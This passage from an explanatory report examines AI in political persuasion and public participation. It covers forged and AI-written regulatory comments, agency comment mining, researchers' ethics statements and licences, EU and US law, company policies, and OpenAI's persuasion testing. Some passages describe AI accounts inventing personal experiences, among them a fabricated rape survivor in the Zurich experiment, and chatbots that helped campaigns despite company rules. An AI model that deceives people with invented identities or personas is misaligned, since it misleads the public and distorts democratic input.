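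More accurate software would not resolve the free-speech objection, because it could help a government punish more people for lawful speech. If 10,000 people hold a lawful view, a perfect system would flag all of them and nobody else, while a flawed system would miss some of them.

A program's measured accuracy also depends on who defines the view it is meant to detect. If officials labeled every criticism of the war in Gaza as support for Hamas, a program that reproduced their labels exactly would score 100% on their test while misdescribing many people. Categories such as "harmful" material and "hostile attitudes" are vague enough to allow this kind of mislabeling. However low the error rate, screening is legitimate only if the government has a lawful and clearly defined target and the people affected can see and dispute the evidence.

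People also change their behaviour when they think a government is watching. Some keep quiet for fear of the consequences, including many whom no system has flagged, and this effect is called the chilling of speech. A student who doesn't know which posts could get her punished has good reason to avoid any that might, because a post matters much less to her than her degree. The unions say that Catch and Revoke has suppressed their members' speech in this way. Their claim is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write.

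Posting anonymously only partly protects users from being identified. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, paid contractors millions of dollars to identify accounts it considered threatening and subpoenaed social media companies for the users' names. Reddit objected that its users' speech was protected.

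The Chinese operations that OpenAI described in February 2026 aimed to silence critics. Their status reports mention dissidents who posted less or stopped posting after harassment. OpenAI could not confirm all of these claims, and several of the named targets were still posting in late 2025. But in the reports, a critic's withdrawal counts as a success whether or not anyone has changed their mind.

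Chilling can also make the screening less accurate. If half the 10,000 people who hold the view stop expressing it and escape detection, the software finds 4,500 of the remaining 5,000 but still wrongly flags 49,500 others. The share of correct flags falls from 15% to about 8%. The first people to go quiet are likely to include those with the most to hide, while people who don't realize their posts could look suspicious will keep posting.

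## Public comments on regulations, mined by agencies and written by machines

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone who sends them. Agencies have begun to use AI to sort these comments, and campaigns can use AI to write them. As a result, agencies may end up using AI to summarise comments that AI wrote.

The volume of comments makes automation attractive. Regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) attributes the growth largely to a few rules that attract huge organised responses. Marcum and Paine, who have both read public comments as federal officials, point out that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments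 arrive and gives more weight to the arguments in them.

### Finding out what support a claim needs

Officials can do little with a comment that only calls a rule terrible. Regulation Room, a website run by Cornell University, tried to get more useful comments from people who had never taken part in rulemaking, and its moderators asked commenters to explain or support what they had written. Park and Cardie (2014), in *Identifying Appropriate Support for Propositions in Online User Comments*, used 1,047 comments from the site to train software to recognise what kind of support each statement needed.

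| Type of statement | Example | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable, from personal experience | I paid $3,000 to rewire my house for a heat pump | evidence, but only if the writer wants to give it |
| Checkable, about anything else | Heat pumps cost more to run than gas heaters | evidence |
| Not checkable | Families should not have to pay for cleaner air | a reason |

The software's average F1 was 0.69. A follow-up, *Conditional Random Fields for Identifying Appropriate Types of Support for Propositions* (Park, Katiyar and Yang, 2015), also took neighbouring statements into account, since a personal story often runs over several sentences, but the overall results were worse.

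With such labels, a website could ask the second commenter for a source before the comment reached the agency. This use of argument mining helps citizens, because a supported comment is harder for officials to dismiss. The labels are less reliable for comments like the one in the first row, which rest on personal experience. Accepting someone's own experience without proof is reasonable, but a language model can invent a different experience for every letter, as the accounts in the Zurich experiment did.

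### Fake comments before language models

In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some online traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

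The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced over 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real people with offers such as gift cards, but most fabricated people's consent instead. James's office did not find that the broadband companies knew this. A 19-year-old college student used software and made-up names to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal. Some comments in the proceeding also carried the names of dead people, according to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018).

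Astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion, reached an enormous scale without language models. Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov without writing fake letters. Anyone who attached a file could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one rule, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another rule, about federal grants, when the true number was closer to 165,000.

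### The campaign against southern California's gas heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 it proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, along with rising sales targets for electric ones, and estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The proposal drew more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for organising letters to officials, while most items on the district's agenda draw fewer than ten comments. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

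Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, used public records to trace the letters to the company. It is less clear whether the people named on the letters had agreed to send them. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the district contacted 172 of these people. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them.

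Three out of five is alarming, but with so few replies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The people who replied may also be unrepresentative, since someone who had never heard of the letter might be especially keen to say so, or might delete the enquiry as spam. Staff also found an email thanking the head of the agency for opposing his own agency's rule, and several messages under different names from a single CiviClick address. The shared address proves little, because a service that sends letters on people's behalf might use one address for all of them.

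The number of letters doesn't prove forgery either. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 letters would be a response rate of about 4%. That is higher than most of the reply rates for campaign texts, but there were two rounds of outreach and some people may have written twice.

The role of AI is disputed. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, Clevinger says the campaign used "personalized 1-to-1 messages" where most platforms use form letters. Futurism reports that CiviClick advertises an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" text. But Clevinger later told the *Los Angeles Times* and Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is "highly skeptical"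 of the denial. The state senator behind a California bill on AI and public participation described the letters as "generated by AI", but nobody has published evidence that settles the question.

Klink has not disclosed who paid for the letters. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but this does not show that the gas company funded the letters.

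It is also uncertain whether the letters decided the vote. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the letters almost certainly influenced it, and Klink says CiviClick made "the ultimate difference". But he said so in what was effectively an advertisement for the company. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened legal action. Two of the seven board members who voted against the rules would have had to switch for them to pass.

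Klink also praised CiviClick for guaranteeing results. A contractor that has promised a set number of letters has a reason to be careless about consent, and the net neutrality contractors had a similar incentive.

A smaller dispute followed around San Francisco. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent the regional air district at least 85 letters opposing similar rules. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not sent the letters submitted in their names. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and the council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

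Whether the Bay Area campaign used AI is also disputed. The Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction* says that the Common Sense Coalition used a company that advertises AI but denies that its own campaign involved any. The district's staff recommended a year's delay after the letters arrived. In November 2026 the district still voted to move forward with its standards, according to Sierra Club's *Bay Area Air District moves forward with nation’s strongest water heater standards* (2026).

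### How agencies sort and count comments

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI for stance detection, labelling each commenter as for, against or neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Both examples come from a Bloomberg report summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

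The summary does not mention extracting commenters' reasons, and sentiment is a poor substitute for them. Someone who writes "It's outrageous that you waited so long to do this" is angry but supports the rule. Former officials also warn that courts could overturn rules made with AI, because agencies have to show reasoned decision-making and usually can't explain how a model reached its conclusions. An agency that stored stance labels with commenters' names would have a list of its opponents.

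Even an accurate tool has trouble with organised campaigns. Suppose 3,000 residents sign the same letter in favour of a rule, while one operator sends 3,000 differently worded letters against it under other people's names. All the operator's letters argue that heat pumps cost too much. The result depends on what the software counts:

| Method | Residents' letters | Operator's letters |
|---|---|---|
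| Count every letter | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Merge letters with similar wording | 1 | up to 3,000 |
| Group letters by argument and count each group | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| List each argument once, without counting | 1 | 1 |

Merging similar letters does the most harm here, because it removes the real people and keeps the fake ones. A simple duplicate detector could use the word-overlap measure with which Tan and colleagues paired forum replies. "Delay the rule because heat pumps cost too much" and "Please postpone this, since families can't afford heat pumps" make the same argument but share only two of their 16 different words, "heat" and "pumps", so their similarity is

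2 / 16 ≈ 0.13

Grouping by argument, as IBM's key point analysis does, would put the two sentences together, but it would also report the operator's argument as the view of 3,000 people.

The Environmental Protection Agency often publishes one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. For a recent rule about which waters federal law protects, Marcum and Haddad found that the agency received 121,798 comments but posted only 2,095, partly because 47 of the posted records stood for mass campaigns. The agency may still consider the full numbers, but a researcher or program that analysed only the published comments would miss most of the people who wrote.

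Listing each argument once removes the reward for repeating it, but an operator can respond by inventing more arguments. The STATe system already varies its themes deliberately. A British service called Objector searches planning applications for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches for residents to use. Officials need time to assess each ground, even if it turns out to be weak.

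### Help for people who have something to say

Objector also shows why people want this help. Its founders, a couple in Kent, built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a building near their home into a mosque. Developers can pay consultants to handle planning rules, while most residents can't. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the California bill, adds that AI can be especially valuable to people with disabilities and others who find it hard to take part.

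Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's author, told Planning Magazine in *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the effort of commenting used to show officials what mattered to people, and that AI can reduce this effort to zero. But effort also depends on free time and education. A night-shift worker whose child has asthma may care more about clean air than a retired engineer who writes three pages. Template letters had already made commenting easy, and a template letter still expresses the opinion of a signer who agrees with it.

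Using AI to help write a letter therefore seems acceptable, but using someone's name without permission is not. The test is whether the person holds the view, has seen the letter and has agreed to send it.

Even real consent is worth less if a campaign misinforms the people it recruits. In his interview, Klink said that one of the South Coast rules concerned air conditioners, but the rules covered furnaces and water heaters. Some opponents called the rules a mandate, although they would still have let people buy gas appliances. A resident who had been told that they could no longer buy one could sincerely object to a rule that nobody had proposed.

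### Checking names or weighing reasons

The South Coast district is considering human verification for all comments. Checking consent afterwards is difficult, because so few people answer. To estimate the share of unauthorised letters to within five percentage points, the district would need about 385 replies. At the response rate it got, it would have to contact

385 / (5 / 172) ≈ 13,200 people

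which is well over half of those named on the letters. It would be easier to contact commenters at their own addresses when a letter arrives and accept it only once they confirm it.

Planning experts quoted by Planning Magazine suggest asking for a ZIP code, which is less intrusive than an identity document. That would filter out some careless submissions, but anyone forging letters from a marketing list probably has the addresses too. Stronger identity checks would stop more forgeries but also deter more real people, who may worry about data leaks, especially noncitizens who fear government monitoring. One compromise is to verify people privately and publish their comments without names.

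Detecting AI-written text would not solve the problem, because people can forge letters by hand and use AI to write honest ones. A California law signed in September 2026 forbids knowingly using AI to fake a person's participation (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). If CiviClick's denial is true, that ban would not have covered the South Coast letters even if all of them had been forged.

Forged comments are less useful when officials weigh the arguments instead of counting the letters. Thousands of letters about the cost of heat pumps contain one main argument, and officials can check it against prices and energy bills regardless of who sent it. This approach suits federal agencies, whose legal duty concerns the substance of comments. It works less well for a board like South Coast's, which includes elected politicians who reasonably want to know how many of their constituents object.

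Comments are a bad way to gauge public support, even when all of them are genuine. The 20,000 letters would come from about 0.1% of the district's residents, and one side would have recruited them. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents could measure support to within about three percentage points if most of those approached agreed to answer.

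## Usage norms proposed by argument researchers

Someone who wanted to send an air quality board thousands of differently worded letters could use methods from published research. Most of that research includes an ethics statement, a short passage near the end of a paper in which the researchers discuss possible harms. Many of these statements also propose rules for how others should use the work, but researchers have no authority over the people who download their software.

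### What researchers ask of their users

La Cava and colleagues, who built software that tags claims and names in debates, ask people to use it as an analytical aid under human supervision and disclaim responsibility for any misuse. Hu concedes that ARGUS, which writes for an imagined audience, carries a heightened risk of manipulation because it works from a target's beliefs and emotional triggers. Hu calls for disclosure of AI-generated arguments, guidelines that prohibit deceptive use, and more research on tracing and detecting such text.

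Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, warn that developers who train models could use findings like theirs to make models more persuasive to specific groups "for harmful purposes", and advise against it. They had three language models reply to political posts from ChangeMyView and compared these replies with human ones that had won deltas, which users award for changing their view. Nearly all the machine replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the paper's title, but they were less likely than the human replies to convey knowledge. Crowdworkers compared 100 pairs of replies and in 83 of them thought the GPT-3.5 reply more likely to change the poster's mind.

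Gong and colleagues intend the Persuasion Index for analysing and auditing text, not for writing it. In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) tested ways for language models to detect manipulation in conversations. They want people to be able to refuse such analysis and want outside auditors to examine the tools.

| Researchers | Request | Who must act | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
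| La Cava and colleagues | Use the tagger as an aid, under human supervision | Anyone who uses it | Usually only the user's own organisation |
| Hu | Disclose AI-written arguments and do not deceive | Whoever deploys the system | The model's provider, if the model is a commercial one |
| Dönmez and Falenska | Do not train models to persuade target groups for harmful purposes | Model developers | Someone with access to the training data |
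| Gong and colleagues | Analyse text with the index, do not generate it | Anyone who downloads it | Usually nobody outside |
| Khanna and colleagues | Get consent and accept audits | Operators of detectors, and governments | Auditors, if someone appoints them |

None of the researchers names a penalty for ignoring the request. Compliance is also hard to check, partly because La Cava and colleagues chose small open models that people could run privately on sensitive material such as legal or medical texts. This keeps the texts away from technology companies, but it also prevents those companies from noticing misuse, as OpenAI did when users asked ChatGPT for help with monitoring tools. The Persuasion Index does not even need a language model to score a text.

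Some of the requests would achieve little even if everyone complied. Hu's disclosure rule covers who wrote an argument but not its purpose, although the chatbot experiments suggest that a warning about purpose is more useful. The phrase "for harmful purposes" is also a problem because every campaign believes its purpose is good. Bamberger and colleagues argue that health advice often fails because it ignores patients' fears or culture, and that tailored messages could do better. A health agency that trained a model to address one group's fears about vaccines would probably satisfy Dönmez and Falenska, but a party that did the same with fears about immigration would claim the same exemption. A ban on specific practices, such as inventing a speaker or hiding a sponsor, would be easier to apply because an outsider could check whether they had occurred.

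### Transparency and detection as safeguards

Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that STATe, their system for searching possible arguments, could help someone find the message most likely to make people vote against their own interests. They defend publishing it by arguing that guarding against manipulative persuasion requires open tools for studying it. For example, researchers could use STATe to find emotionally abusive patterns and then steer models away from them.

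STATe records its choices, which makes them easy to inspect, but the operator keeps that record and voters see only the finished argument. Publishing the method therefore helps people who study persuasion in general more than those investigating a particular campaign.

Gong and colleagues make the stronger claim that the transparency of their index "is itself a safeguard". A journalist can paste a speech into the public website and see which words produced a high score, but a campaign can just as easily generate a hundred drafts and keep the one that scores highest. The index is intended only for analysis, but no technical measure prevents this other use. The campaign might not gain much, because the index was poor at predicting which forum replies changed minds.

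Quensel and colleagues, who studied storytelling and hedging, reassure readers that the effects they found are very small. They also warn that if research shows certain ways of arguing to be weak, people may use the finding, even without bad intent, to discredit disadvantaged groups who argue in those ways.

Khanna and colleagues warn of a similar problem with manipulation detectors, which people could use in politics to "discredit opponents or control narratives". They collected 220 conversations from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, in which contestants scheme to vote one another out, and had five students label 11 manipulation techniques. A detector that applied their definitions faithfully could mark much of an ordinary election debate as manipulative, because the techniques include accusing someone of being at fault or selfish, and lowering a victim's defences through charm,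 emotional appeal or logical reasoning.

It would also make many mistakes. The students agreed only moderately (kappa 0.43), and GPT-4o's accuracy in identifying the techniques was 0.42 with the researchers' best method. Its reported F1 score of 0.37 looks wrong, because F1 cannot exceed the average of precision (0.31) and recall (0.20) if all three are calculated the same way.

Khanna and colleagues recommend using detectors only in high-risk settings such as abuse and fraud. This is one of the clearer limits any of these researchers propose, and it seems to rule out scoring candidates' speeches. But Khanna and colleagues also list politics among the areas where detection could make communication fairer.

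### Judging whether an emotional appeal is justified

In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) tried to make a norm measurable by software. They start from the view of many philosophers that an emotion can be reasonable. In one example they cite, fear of a terrorist attack is justified if it rests on intelligence reports, while jealousy based on a hunch is not. Argument researchers, by contrast, often treat emotional appeals as fallacies, and DISPUTool includes them among its six types of fallacy.

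The researchers conclude that the premises must justify both the conclusion and the emotion. People read an emotional argument with some context, rated it on four criteria, and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 5. The weights in the table come from a regression that predicts the overall rating from the four criteria. The last two columns show how closely each of two language models' ratings correlates with the human ratings.

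| Criterion | Question | Weight | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical support | Does the context support the argument? | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Emotional fit | Does this kind of emotion suit the situation? | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Proportionality | Does the evidence warrant an appeal this strong? | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Acceptability | Is the appeal acceptable under social and cultural norms? | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
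| Overall rating | How justified is the appeal? | | 0.31 | 0.35 |

In the tax debate, a frightening warning about clinic closures would rate high on proportionality if a published budget showed that the clinics would lose their funding, and low if its only source were an anonymous post. Chen and Eger tested such differences by having language models rewrite contexts, for instance replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet. They also had models add emotion to neutral arguments.

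The dataset has 1,176 pairs of arguments and contexts, drawn from British parliamentary debates about war and migration and from Wikipedia material on everyday controversies. Only 294 pairs, a quarter of the total, combine a real argument with a real context. Invented variants let researchers change one thing at a time, but they may be easier to judge than real speeches.

Appeals without logical support still received average ratings between 2.4 and 2.7 out of 5, so people did not treat the first condition, logical support, as strictly necessary. Among 893 pairs of arguments with the same context, the more emotional one received a lower rating only 20.7% of the time, so stronger emotion did not generally count against an argument either. These readers were bothered by emotion that was out of proportion to the evidence or socially unacceptable, and a rule against strong emotion would not address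 that.

The annotators disagreed a lot. Five people rated each item, and Chen and Eger kept the three in each batch who agreed most with the others. Even after this selection, the correlations between annotators' ratings were only 0.29 to 0.39, and they would presumably be lower without it. The models' correlations with the combined human ratings are in much the same range, so their poor results may partly reflect noise in the labels, which a better model could not fix.

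Acceptability has the largest weight and depends most on who is judging. All the annotators lived in Britain or the United States and had degrees. Their views on refugees may have affected whether they found an angry speech about refugees acceptable. A social media platform that used these labels to filter posts would enforce the norm automatically, but the filter might mostly suppress appeals that educated British and American readers dislike. An unpopular minority with good reason to be angry would be at particular risk of having its posts suppressed.

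The method also does not check whether the context is true or complete. A campaign that invents a clinic closure and describes it in alarming terms could score well. Chen and Eger acknowledge that someone could use their data to write more persuasive emotional appeals. Their precaution is to present the task as evaluation, which does not limit how others use the data.

### Review before publication

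For their 2023 paper *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners in language technology about dual use. They used the answers to define dual use for the field as the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts. They also proposed a dual-use checklist that conferences could add to their existing ethics procedures.

A checklist limited to "intentional" misuse would leave out some of the harms in this field. For example, an official who trusts a faulty stance label could refuse a student's visa without intending any misuse. La Cava and colleagues' request addresses this kind of mistake.

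By 2025, the field's main conferences required authors to complete a general checklist on responsible research, which covered whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work and the licences and intended uses of anything they released. Reviewers could refer a worrying paper for a separate ethics review. Conferences can demand changes or reject a paper, but they have no power over someone who later downloads the code. Discussing a risk is also easier than reducing it. DeepDebater's list of five risks, for example, includes no countermeasures.

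### What the licences allow

A request in an ethics statement becomes a condition of use only if the licence repeats it. Khanna and colleagues write that their conversations are "strictly for non-commercial use", but the licence they announce, Creative Commons CC BY 4.0, allows commercial use by anyone who credits the source. A consultant accused of breaking the rule could point to that licence. The original transcripts came from the website Fandom under a licence that normally requires adaptations to carry the same or compatible terms, and CC BY is more permissive. Even a consistent ban on commercial use would not stop a government or a party's volunteers from using the conversations.

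Bamberger et al. and Gong et al. both describe their software as open source. By the standard definition, an open-source licence can't exclude any field of activity, so it can't prohibit political persuasion or restrict the Persuasion Index to analysis.

The underlying model's licence is sometimes stricter than the researchers' own request. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, one of three models that La Cava and colleagues adapted, forbids deceptive uses, including presenting its output as human-written. The licence for Mistral 7B, which worked best, has no such limits, so a campaign could choose that model to avoid Meta's restrictions.

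Researchers could write restrictions on use into their licences, but their work would then no longer be open source in the standard sense. Such terms might deter a consultancy that cares about its reputation, but they would do little to stop a covert operation, because the copyright holder would have to discover the breach and then identify someone to sue.

### Open or gated release

Even if licences restrain few people, researchers can still decide what to release and to whom. Open release lets others repeat tests, find errors and build defences. It also gives small newsrooms and civic groups the same tools as large campaigns. But nobody can recall the files once they are released, and an attacker can use a persuasive system immediately, while a defender first has to build something with it.

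Gated release, which limits access to approved people, gives defenders more time. But the companies with the most persuasive models could end up deciding who may examine them. A researcher who wanted to show that a company's chatbot favoured one party might need that company's permission.

The case for restricting access depends on how much an attacker would have to spend to rebuild what is withheld. Chen and Eger paid their annotators about €2,500, which many campaigns could afford, so keeping their dataset private would delay very few people. ARGUS is mainly a series of instructions to existing models, and a competent programmer could probably recreate it from the published description. The conversations used to train Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model would be much more expensive to replace, so withholding data like that would considerably slow anyone trying to copy the model. Outside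 auditors could still examine the data under supervision, preferably with access controlled by an institution that neither sells models nor works for a campaign.

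## Laws and company rules applied to these cases

Argument researchers can only ask people to use their software responsibly, but governments can impose fines and the companies that run commercial models can close accounts. Few of these government and company rules mention argument technology. The rules apply to particular steps, such as recording someone's political opinions, targeting an advertisement or running a chatbot, so a campaign that uses the software lawfully at one step can still break the law with it at the next.

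### European limits on political data and targeting

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives data about political opinions special protection, as it does data about health and religion. An organisation may process such data only under one of a short list of exceptions. These include explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and data that parties keep on their members, former members and regular contacts.

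The exception for public data covers the opinions people post on forums, but not what a program infers from them. Someone who posts "We must reduce taxes because families are struggling" has not published a guess about which party she votes for, which is the kind of data rhetorical profiling produces. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data revealing a sensitive fact only by inference have the same protection as data that state it directly, and in 2023 that this holds even if the inference is wrong.

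The European Union's political advertising regulation, number 2024/900, adds stricter limits for online advertisements. Since 10 October 2025, a campaign may use personal data to target them only if it meets three conditions:

- It collected the data from the person concerned.
- The person gave explicit consent, separately, to the use of the data for political advertising.
- The targeting does not involve profiling based on political opinions or other specially protected data.

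The third condition applies even if a voter consents, so a party can't target her with online advertisements based on political views that software inferred from her arguments. Newsletters to members and subscribers are exempt, as long as the party does not use personal data to choose who gets which message. Breaking the targeting rules can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

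The regulation restricts the use of personal data to target online advertisements. A database that just helps a party choose its general message only has to satisfy the GDPR, so the European news site Pulse Z probably goes too far when it concludes that building a legal database of potential voters "has become nearly impossible".

### The AI Act's ban and disclosure duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, takes effect in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the stage that matters most for campaign tools.

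| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to disclose chatbots and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

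The AI Act's ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that wins votes with accurate facts is clearly outside the ban. Inventing a rape survivor is a deceptive technique, but a regulator would still have to show that a changed opinion or vote was a significant harm. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, complains in *Prohibited artificial intelligence practices under the AI Act* that the official guidance on the ban lacks concrete election examples.

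The disclosure duties are easier to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain that people must learn at the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, including a bot on a social network. AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, must also disclose whom they are acting for. This duty does not cover a reply that a person has properly reviewed and sent, but the mere possibility of human review is not enough.

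Under a separate duty, anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about politics or other matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking. Private correspondence does not count as published, so a party could send AI-drafted letters to individual voters without this label. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

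These duties would probably not have stopped the Zurich experiment even if they had been in force, because they exempt systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The GDPR and research ethics still apply to such systems.

### Campaign tools that voters never see

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems intended "for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people are "not directly exposed" to, such as tools that organise campaigns "from an administrative or logistical point of view". High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.

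Suppose a party gathers 50,000 emails about a planned data centre. Its software extracts each writer's claims and reasons, finds that many opponents fear higher water bills, and drafts a message about water for staff to edit and send. Voters then read text drafted by software they never use.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the party good reason to think its tool is exempt. They exclude software that selects topics for a campaign, which is close to what the mining does, and software that drafts political messages for a party to review and deliver.

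Other passages support including it. Finding the reason most likely to persuade a voter is neither administration nor logistics. The draft also states that human involvement does not change whether a system's purpose makes it high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with exempting a drafting tool because staff review its text. Regulators are also supposed to assess linked components as a whole, so that a developer can't escape the rules by splitting a system in two. However, that passage concerns systems that influence "an individual decision", and it seems to be about decisions that others make about a person, such as whether to grant someone benefits. It is unclear whether a voter's own choice counts.

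Under the draft, software that decides who sees which political advertisement is high-risk, although voters see only the advertisement and never the software's calculations. This suggests that the exception should cover the party's tool if it drafts one leaflet about water for everyone, but not if it assigns the water message to people who wrote about water and a different message to people who wrote about noise. Having a staff member approve 50,000 of these assignments at once should not bring the tool within the exception.

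The party could reply that the drafting exclusion does not distinguish between one leaflet and 50,000 personal letters, and it might win on the draft's wording. Profiling people does not by itself make a system high-risk. The AI Act lets developers exempt systems that do only minor tasks, such as checking the tone of finished campaign texts, unless those systems profile people, but this rule applies only to systems already in the high-risk category.

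EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) proposes including voter analysis whenever its output "feeds directly into voter-facing influence activities". This would close the gap but might make the software behind the single leaflet high-risk. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

The requirements won't apply for another year. A system put on the market before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so developers have a reason to launch early. A campaign can't avoid the requirements merely by using a general-purpose chatbot. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, explains that a user who puts such a system to a high-risk use may take on the developer's obligations.

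### US rules on bots, calls and political speech

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's protection for political opinions, and campaigns routinely buy data on voters. Federal law is stricter about how campaigns contact people. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers, including political ones, to get consent before calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the law, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

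The rule for text messages is looser. A sender needs consent if it uses an automatic dialling system, but the Supreme Court decided in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that such a system must use a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that texts voters from a stored list usually doesn't use such a generator. It therefore usually doesn't need a voter's consent to have an AI text her arguments about the data centre, though it would need her consent to have an AI voice phone her with the same arguments.

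California's 2018 bot law bans using a bot to communicate online with someone in the state with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law has large gaps, because prosecutors must prove intent and using a bot to argue about a policy that is not on the ballot does not count as trying to influence a vote in an election. "Online" refers to public-facing websites and apps, so it is unclear whether the law covers ordinary text messages.

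Newer state laws cover other parts of the problem. For example, North Dakota requires disclosure of AI-generated political content, and California bans using AI to fake public participation.

Any broader restriction would have to survive the First Amendment, which protects political speech especially strongly. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld the right to distribute anonymous political leaflets. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military honours and rejected the idea that false statements lack protection merely because they are false. In August 2025, a federal judge relied on the First Amendment to strike down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content.

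Disclosure rules have a better chance than bans of surviving a court challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court removed limits on corporate election spending but upheld requirements to identify who pays for political advertisements. A law requiring campaigns to tell voters when they are talking to a chatbot resembles those requirements. A ban on choosing the most effective argument for each voter would probably fail because it would restrict something canvassers have long done.

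### What the companies forbid and what they test

Company rules can go further than US law because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private businesses. The three largest American developers set different rules in their 2024 and 2025 policies.

| Company and date of policy | Ordinary campaigning | Profiling and deception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Forbids political campaigning and lobbying | Forbids election interference and inferring people's sensitive attributes |
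| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allows it, after an earlier ban | Forbids deceptive political uses and targeting voters |
| Google, December 2024 | No general ban | Forbids passing off AI text as human-written in order to deceive |

OpenAI's rule is the simplest to state, but it forbids a volunteer's honest leaflet along with a deceptive bot. Anthropic's rule distinguishes between them, so the company has to judge from a user's requests which one the user is making. Neither rule guarantees that a model will refuse, as the March 2026 comparison of chatbots with campaign advertisements showed. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on detecting misuse and closing accounts.

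The companies also decide which dangers to test for before releasing a model. OpenAI used to include persuasion among the risks that could delay a release. Its safety checks for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, compared articles written by AI on political topics with articles by professional writers. The AI-written articles were not more persuasive overall, though they did better in three of 12 comparisons. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from text as only just reaching "medium".

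To test how persuasive GPT-4o's voice mode was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Recorded AI messages had 78% of the effect of recorded human messages, and live AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the effects were close to zero.

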